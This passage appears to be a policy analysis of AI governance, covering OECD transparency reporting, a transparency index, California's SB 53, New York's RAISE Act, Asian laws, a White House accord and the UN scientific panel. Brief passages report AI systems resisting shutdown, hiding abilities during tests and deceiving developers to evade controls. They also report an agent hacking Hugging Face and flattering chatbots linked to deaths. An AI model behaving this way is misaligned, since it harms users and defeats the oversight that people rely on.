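Most organisations told users that they were dealing with AI, for instance through a disclaimer. Far fewer, mainly a handful of large companies, had technical methods such as watermarks or signed metadata. A disclaimer on a chatbot's page does not help someone who sees a copied image elsewhere, so the harder half of the G7's request on labelling was still mostly unmet.

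The OECD also found that companies selling to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. A bank that buys a loan-scoring system could therefore learn a good deal about it that the bank's customers would not.

Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports and found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their testing but rarely gave results, such as error rates. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. The form's wording was partly responsible, because many questions asked whether an organisation did something and let it decide how much to explain.

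The reports were also hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, one focused on particular models, and ten covered both. Some of the best-known model developers gave vague answers or linked to documents on their own websites, which they can change or delete.

Several companies told the OECD that filling in the form had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. This is some evidence that the exercise was useful inside the companies, though the public cannot observe the benefit.

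### The version of May 2026

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the Hiroshima reporting framework on 28 May, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. The new form has fewer open-ended questions, covers AI agents, and has separate tracks for model developers, application developers and deployers. Organisations had asked for simpler, role-specific questions, and Bogen and colleagues had recommended them too. The announced changes do not include outside checks on the answers. Eligibility still depends on where an organisation is based, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

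More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version, about twice the number that had reported before. Many are small French companies, which fits the OECD's aim of attracting smaller firms. The list includes Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Anthropic and Google reported in the first round, and the OECD accepts reports at any time, so their absence does not mean they have withdrawn.

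The next analysis was to draw on reports submitted by 1 September 2026. The OECD has since begun a series of articles on the reports. The first was *Inside AI risk management*, followed by *Governing agentic AI*, which covers AI agents.

### An outside measure of openness

Participants in the first round strongly objected to any ranking of their reports, telling the OECD that it could penalize honest reporting and discourage companies from taking part. But researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT do rank companies, in the Foundation Model Transparency Index ("foundation model" is another term for a general-purpose model). The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025.

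The index has 100 indicators, and a company gets a point for each one on which it discloses enough. Thirty-four cover what went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested for them. The remaining 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company responds to misuse.

The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write a report on their main model as of May 2025. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public material, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores or disclose more information, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

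| Company | Index score, 2025 | In the OECD's first 19 reports | Pledged to use version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | No | No |
| Writer | 72 | No | No |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | 46 | Yes | No |
| Google | 41 | Yes | No |
| Amazon | 39 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | 35 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Meta | 31 | No | No |
| Alibaba | 26 | Not eligible | Not eligible |
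| Mistral AI | 18 | No | Yes |
| Midjourney | 14 | No | No |
| xAI | 14 | No | No |

Wan and colleagues give lower scores for Anthropic (43) and Meta (28) in some places than in their table, but only the table's scores average to the published 40.69.

IBM, the top scorer, is not a frontier developer. It estimated the cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, and it has less to lose by describing such a model than a company that has spent far more. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training run took, although several laws use that figure to decide who is covered. Regulators may be able to get the figure privately, but outsiders cannot check whether a model is over a legal threshold.

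### Where the two pictures differ

The OECD concluded from the first reports that transparency was "becoming a norm, not an exception". However, the index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which is evidence against that conclusion.

Both results can mislead. The OECD studied companies that volunteered, which are likely to be more open than those that did not. The 2025 index was harder than the previous one, with only nine of its 100 indicators unchanged. It also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged 21.5 points. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

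Some companies disclosed less than before, however. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Google was so late with its documents on Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers complained, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The two sources differ most on evidence of safety. In the OECD's early findings, all the organisations said they had several layers of safeguards. In the index, eight of 13 companies listed the safeguards they had added to a model after its main training, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well these worked. Five named the outsiders they hire to assess risks: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google did not, although it had filed a report with the OECD. These findings are compatible because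 a company can truthfully say that it has safeguards and outside testers without publishing the information needed to judge them.

A company's participation in one exercise is also little guide to its participation in the other. Microsoft reported to the OECD but declined to take part in the index, while IBM was not on the OECD's first list but got the highest score in the index's history.

The companies' warning about rankings has some support. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that the share of companies agreeing to write a report fell from 74% to 30% in one year. But scoring has also led companies to disclose information they had not volunteered, with new disclosures on an average of 16.6 indicators in 2024. Eight of the 13 companies in the latest edition now describe how they protect their models from theft, partly because the researchers asked. Wang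 and colleagues had found the least evidence on this subject when they scored the White House commitments.

A ranking therefore seems to work on companies that care about their score, and the OECD's gentler approach brings in some companies that would refuse to be ranked. Governments could combine the two by asking for a few figures that every company must report in the same way, such as the number of outside tests before release. Bogen and colleagues recommend adding quantitative measures and stating which parts of a report have been audited.

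### Incidents and hazards

A company's report describes how it intends to handle risks. Incident reports describe what went wrong, and for those the OECD first had to settle what counts. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), it defined an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be:

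- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- damage to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so the term includes near misses. If a bank's loan-scoring system unlawfully rejects hundreds of people because of their ethnic origin, that is an incident, but if the bank finds the fault in a trial and fixes it before scoring any applicants, that is a hazard. The distinction is less clear for frontier models because experts disagree about which laboratory results could "plausibly" lead to harm.

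Since November 2023 the OECD has also run a public database, now called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software searches news articles from around the world for events involving AI, groups articles that appear to cover the same event, and sorts the events by type of harm, industry and other features. This method is cheap and needs no cooperation from companies. It is also quick enough that a regulator can find examples of a new kind of fraud, for instance, within days.

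It is much less useful for measuring whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in each of two years, and journalists report 5% of them in the first year and 10% in the second. The count doubles from 50 to 100, but only the coverage has changed. Some kinds of incident are also more likely to be reported than others. A deepfake of a politician will make the news in many countries, but an applicant who was wrongly refused a loan may not know that software was involved, and a near miss inside a company usually doesn't become public. Incidents in countries with few journalists, or in languages that the monitoring software covers poorly, are also easy to miss. Articles seldom give the details an engineer would need, such as which version of a model failed.

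Reports from the people involved could fill some of these gaps. In February 2025 the OECD published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, which sets out 29 items of information that a report may contain. Only seven are mandatory, to keep the minimum report short. The others include details of the people harmed, the industry, the data and the model.

If regulators in three countries each received one complaint about the same loan scorer, each might treat it as an isolated mistake. If every form had the same fields, they could see that all three complaints concerned one product and warn banks elsewhere. A developer could send much the same report to several authorities. Researchers could also compare rates of harm, but they would need usage figures for each system, which companies rarely publish. In the 2025 transparency index, no company gave detailed figures on how much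 people used its main model.

A shared form does not require anyone to fill it in, but some laws now require developers to report serious incidents. In the Paris Call of November 2026, several governments and companies also promised to share alerts about such incidents. Unless these schemes use compatible definitions, the same event could count as serious in one country and go unreported in another.

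Companies vary in how much they voluntarily disclose about incidents. The OECD found that several publish updates on incidents and exchange information about threats. The index scores such disclosure together with related practices, such as rewards for people who find flaws, and companies earned 43% of the available points on average. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, made incident reporting one of four practices on which it assessed 13 model providers, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

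### The G7 at Évian

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, less than three weeks after the OECD launched version 2.0. France invited executives from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Salesforce, as well as several start-ups. Some of those invited proposed new standards bodies at the working lunch.

The leaders adopted nine declarations. Tanner and colleagues report that the most concrete commitments on AI concerned children. Governments want companies to build safety in from the start and to make AI systems suit the user's age, for example by changing how a chatbot talks to a child. They also promised coordinated action against AI-generated child abuse material, and compatible rules in place of separate national ones.

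Leaders also discussed incident sharing, along with supply chains and AI infrastructure. But their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

The omission does not end the process, since digital ministers had dealt with it in May and the OECD runs it day to day. But the leaders missed an opportunity to ask Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to use the new form. France had invited all three companies, which came from groups that had not pledged to use it. The government of Kenya, one of five partner countries at the summit, supports the Hiroshima process, but in January Kenyan organisations still could not submit a report. Bogen and colleagues suggested that month that governments could create a stronger incentive by taking a good report into account when they decide which companies to buy from or fund.

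## National and state laws

Several governments outside the EU have put parts of the voluntary agreements into law, mostly the parts about disclosure. Reporting to the OECD is voluntary, for example, but since 1 January 2026 California has been able to fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to publish a safety framework. The Trump administration prefers to keep such agreements voluntary and has tried to limit what American states can do.

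### California's SB 53

California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool.

The Act, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must:

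- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year
- publish a report with each new model, summarising its catastrophic risks, the test results and the part outsiders played in the assessment
- send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers

Smaller developers of such models need only publish basic facts, such as a model's intended uses. Developers of any size must report critical safety incidents and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious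 crime without human supervision, or by escaping control. The Act does not cover harms such as bias in loan scoring.

The framework comes from the same industry practice as the Seoul commitments. Legislators noted that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. However, it sets no capability threshold or minimum safeguards, and a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause would therefore be hard to challenge under SB 53.

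California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law's narrow definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but it covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI may not have had to report it in California unless the incident met the deception condition.

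The whistleblower rules protect employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a serious danger or a breach of the Act. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Engineers in other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

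Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.01% of revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to $300 million for breaking its rules on general-purpose models.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original bill had a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a cost threshold of $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains.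 The final version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, uses California's definitions instead. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The clearest difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York. New York is creating an office in its financial services department to run the scheme. The office can write further rules, so the two laws may diverge again. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no separate section on whistleblowers.

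The maximum penalty under the RAISE Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. People harmed by a model cannot sue under the Act, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It resembles the EU's AI Act more than California's law because it covers both developers and deployers, including foreign companies whose AI affects people in Korea. Developers and deployers must tell users in advance when a service relies on generative or "high-impact" AI, and label generated content.

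High-impact uses include medical devices, recruitment and loan screening. A Korean bank that scores applicants with AI must plan how to manage the risks, have people oversee the system, and be able to explain its results and main criteria as far as technically possible. Of the six sets of rules here, Korea's is the most useful to loan applicants.

Korea imposes separate safety duties on developers of the largest models, and a government decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. These developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A developer that skips its risk assessment would be fined only if it then ignored an order to correct the failure.

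Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion law in May 2025, mainly to encourage research and use. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but the law does not specifically require them to publish anything or test a model. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance. It must also write guidelines in line with international norms, but agreements such as the G7's Hiroshima code remain voluntary. The law has no penalties, so the government has to rely on companies' concern for their reputations and on older laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

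### China and India

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service that can influence the public. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator before offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed a separate registration for generative AI. Models that companies use only internally are exempt.

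A technical document from February 2024 set out what the assessment involves. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from political content and discrimination to privacy. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. These pass marks are firmer than anything in SB 53, but most concern what a model writes, and a model could meet them and still be good at hacking.

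China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies must put a visible or audible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that could mislead people. They must also put a hidden label identifying the provider in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users when they find one. Regulators can order corrections, suspend a service or apply the penalties in other laws. China began requiring labels on deepfakes in January 2023, before the G7 wrote its code asking companies to mark AI-generated content.

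India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 recommend voluntary risk assessments, ways for people to complain, and a national database of AI incidents. The government decided that India did not need a separate AI law yet, but it amended its internet rules. Since 20 February 2026, services that create or host realistic AI-generated images, audio or video have had to label them. A platform that doesn't comply can lose its legal immunity for what users post.

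| Place | Whom the rules cover | What they must disclose, and to whom | Risk process | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Frameworks and model reports to the public; incidents and internal risks to the state | The developer writes a framework and must follow it | Up to $1 million per violation |
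| New York, from January 2027 | The same developers | Much the same, with incidents due in 72 hours | The same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea | Developers and deployers | Notices and labels to users; results for the largest models to the ministry | Required for high-impact uses and the largest models | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period |
| Japan | Anyone developing or using AI in business | Nothing specific | Voluntary guidelines | None |
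| China | Public generative AI services and platforms | Labels to users; assessments and algorithm details to the regulator | Testing before launch | Suspension, or penalties in other laws |
| India | Services that create or host realistic synthetic media | Labels to users | Voluntary guidelines | Loss of immunity for users' posts |

### One model under different laws

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and the model uses all its parameters on every token. The rule of thumb gives 6 × 400 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹², or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This hypothetical model is close in size to Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model that three government institutes tested in 2024.

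In the EU, the model is at 3.6 times the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so the duties for systemic risk apply unless the developer obtains an exception. In California, New York and South Korea, the model reaches 36% of the threshold, so the developer has none of the frontier duties. In China, the developer would have to register the model before offering it to the public, even if it were a hundredth of the size. Japan and India have no compute threshold.

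The answers differ because legislators had different targets. The EU wanted to cover the most capable models that existed when it negotiated the Act. The American figure first appeared in Biden's Executive Order 14110, which was aimed mainly at the next generation of models. China's officials are concerned with what the public sees, and a model's size matters little for that.

The company could still cross the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations later by training a model with the same number of parameters on about 42 trillion tokens. California also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), so another 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations of such training would also be enough. By 1 January 2027, California's technology department must advise legislators on whether to change the definition.

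### Washington and the states

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override state laws, but it was still deadlocked on AI in late September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

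By then the administration had become more concerned about safety. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the government's May testing agreements as a sharp change from its earlier approach. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The final text reduced the government's access to new models from the 90 days proposed in a draft to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

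The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* covers models based on their hacking ability rather than their training compute. Officials measure this ability with a classified test, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help select those partners. The order forbids using these provisions to require a licence or approval before release.

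Officials settled the details with leading AI companies on 4 August but did not publish them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders cannot tell whether the 400-billion-parameter model would qualify. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, complained that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only companies know its contents. Both criticisms are fair, because a company that needs the government's goodwill may find a voluntary review hard to refuse, and the public cannot check how good the review is.

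### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six company leaders signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the term Trump now uses for AI. The six leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

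According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended), including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes problems.
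3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord's text says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. They add that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

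The accord had no deadlines at first. In early December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

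The accord goes further than SB 53 on outside audits. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but does not clearly require it to use any. Under the accord, however, each company hires its own auditor, and the four steps do not include publishing the results. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. State law could still make the accord partly enforceable, because a company that falsely claimed an auditor had approved its controls on catastrophic risk could face a penalty in California.

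### One rulebook or several

"Framework" now means nearly the same thing in California, New York and the EU's code of practice, and OpenAI wrote one document for both the Californian and European rules. Definitions of "incident" differ more. A biased loan-scoring system can cause an AI incident under the OECD's definition but not a critical safety incident under California's. "Transparency" can mean a report on catastrophic risk in California, a reason for a refused loan in South Korea or, in China, a label that lets the authorities trace a video to its source. The shared vocabulary makes the laws easier to compare, but a company that complies with one may still have to do most of the work of complying with another.

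The industry argues for a single rulebook mainly on the grounds of cost. After Trump's June order, Caleb Max, in the National Artificial Intelligence Association's *Response to WH Executive Order*, called on Congress to pass one federal standard and end the "conflicting patchwork" of state laws. Different reporting deadlines add little to companies' costs, since a company can work to the shortest one, but different definitions add more because lawyers have to examine each event under each law. Safety is another argument for a single standard, since a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is equally dangerous in every state.

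Compliance costs are a weaker argument against frontier AI laws than against other AI laws. Most duties in the California and New York frontier laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford lawyers. Small firms are more exposed to state rules on chatbots and automated decisions, the areas where Duball finds most state lawmaking.

Supporters of local variation can point out that the states acted while Congress did not. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then copied most of it, so state laws differ less than critics suggest. New York's shorter deadline will also show whether companies can produce useful reports in three days. The case for variation is stronger in lending and hiring, because countries have different discrimination laws and courts.

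A common rule for frontier models would make sense if it were at least as strict as the state laws it replaced. Officials in California and New York can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own state's, though California requires the federal standard to be at least substantially equivalent to its own. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the September accord contains an incident-reporting standard.

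## The United Nations and UNESCO

California, South Korea and the EU can regulate AI themselves, but many countries have no AI law and no seat in the G7, the OECD or the network of testing institutes. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of them. All 118 can take part in the UN's own work on AI. The UN's AI agreements have the widest membership of any, but they are among the most general, and none binds a company.

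### UNESCO's recommendation on ethics

UNESCO is the UN agency for education, science and culture. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, its 193 members adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which is still the most widely adopted text on deployment ethics. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

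The Recommendation has ten principles, including fairness, privacy, human oversight and accountability, and applies them to eleven policy areas, such as health, education and work. On paper, it offers someone refused a loan more than the G7's code does. She should know that an AI system contributed to the decision, be able to get the reasons if the decision affects her rights, and be able to put her case to a member of staff who can correct the decision. UNESCO's members also agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, more than three years before the EU's ban on social scoring took effect.

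The applicant cannot enforce any of this because the Recommendation is voluntary, and each government decides how far to write it into law. It also sets no capability threshold and no special duties for developers of frontier models.

UNESCO designed a Readiness Assessment Methodology to help governments apply its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Governments that want an assessment work with UNESCO and local researchers, who complete a long questionnaire on five subjects: law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. The answers include figures, such as the share of people online, and judgements, such as how well a data protection law works in practice. Officials, companies, academics and civil society groups discuss the results. The researchers then write a country report that identifies gaps and recommends next steps,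 but UNESCO does not rank the countries.

By 2025 more than 70 countries had begun an assessment, according to UNESCO, but far fewer had published a finished one. Chile was the first to complete it, in 2023. In May 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. This is probably the best-known sign that an assessment influenced policy, although UNESCO was not the only influence, since the bill sorts AI systems by risk much as the EU's AI Act does.

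A readiness report can show that a country has no rules on buying AI for public services, but not whether banks or hospitals treat people better afterwards. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the same gap across the field. The panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument, which rarely measure real-world effectiveness.

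### From two resolutions to two new bodies

On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, proposed by the United States. The resolution called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and encouraged testing before deployment. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by China on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Each country supported the other's proposal. Neither resolution is binding. Together they cover safety and capacity, two priorities that governments and other groups later ranked differently.

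Secretary-General António Guterres asked 39 experts to advise him on governing AI. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange on standards, a network for building capacity, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The experts considered a new international agency but did not recommend one at that stage.

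Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact three days later, as part of a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, they promised to create the panel and start the dialogue. But the advisers' warnings about a few companies' power over AI were largely absent from it, as McNeil (2026) points out in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*. The global fund was still only a proposal in July 2026.

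The General Assembly set up both bodies on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325.

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, each serving in a personal capacity | Governments of all UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| What it produces | An annual report, and briefs on particular subjects | Discussions, which the two co-chairs summarise |
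| What it may not do | Cover military AI, prescribe policy or set rules | Cover military AI |
| How long it lasts | Members' terms end in February 2029 | One more session, in May 2027 |

Governments disagreed over how much influence they should have on the UN's AI panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have a bigger role in nominating experts and a loose link through which to guide the panel's administration. Wealthier countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

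The Secretary-General proposed the panel's 40 members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and no other country has more than one. Eight members come from African countries, whereas Kenya is the only African member of the testing network. At the appointment, Britain stressed independence and scientific rigour, while China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" in the panel's work, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Ukraine supported the panel but was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia.

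The panel treats the military exclusion in its mandate as extending to chemical and biological misuse where the military domain is involved, but it can study whether AI helps a terrorist group make a biological weapon.

### The panel's findings

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The report covers seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
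- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The panel concluded that AI's abilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. There is no scientific guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some can also recognise when they are being tested and could hide dangerous abilities. The panel noted that developers set their own risk thresholds without standardised evaluation or outside verification, and that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share. Outside groups had found the same weaknesses in the Seoul commitments, but this time the finding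 came from experts appointed by the General Assembly.

The panel gave as much attention to harm that is already happening. It cited an estimate that sexualised deepfakes had been made from images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South. It also linked severe mental health incidents, including deaths, to chatbots that flatter users and confirm whatever they believe. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has rendered "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". In most countries, patients and officials use models that other people built and tested, usually in other languages.

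Those models come from only a few places. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. Private companies produced 91% of notable new models. The cluster figures cover only those that researchers know about, so the true shares may differ, but a few secret facilities would hardly change the shares of most countries. The panel concluded that countries are divided by their capacity to influence how AI develops as well as by their access to it. A government that relies on foreign models and cloud services may get the benefits of AI but lose practical control over its safeguards.

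Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. Bengio took the same approach with the International AI Safety Report, on which the panel drew. Two of the panel's statements still sound like policy advice, although the panel left out who should act and how. It wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and it called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists.

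On 21 September the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. Researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. According to Bengio, all three came together that summer in a real system outside the laboratory. The immediate lesson concerned basic cybersecurity practices, which the panel found had been overlooked. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

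### Criticism of the panel's independence

Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), a week after the preliminary report. They found that the panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions. The panel also published no declarations of its members' interests, whereas the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations. The researchers stress that they have no evidence that anyone captured the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, belonged to the advisory body that proposed the panel.

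They also object to the panel's methods. They say the panel criticises developers for testing their own models but relies heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and groups close to them. It was supposed to document disagreement, yet it presents a "broad consensus" without explaining how it handled minority views. It also does not explain why it gave so much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of its best-known members research.

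The criticism about money and interests is the strongest, because the panel could fix this by publishing a few pages. The other criticisms are less clear-cut. On the economy, for example, the panel set out forecasts that differ by a factor of ten or more, and it reported both studies that found job losses among young American workers and Danish studies that found almost no effect. Two of its seven domains are mainly about rights, culture and children. Tucker and colleagues are still right that readers cannot tell how the panel chose its priorities.

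They also asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as governments do when they approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line. The preliminary report had already partly answered this by stating that the panel had full discretion over the content and that its members had promised not to take instructions from any government. In September the panel added that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", though it did not present this as a reply to critics. It did not address the questions about donations and personal interests.

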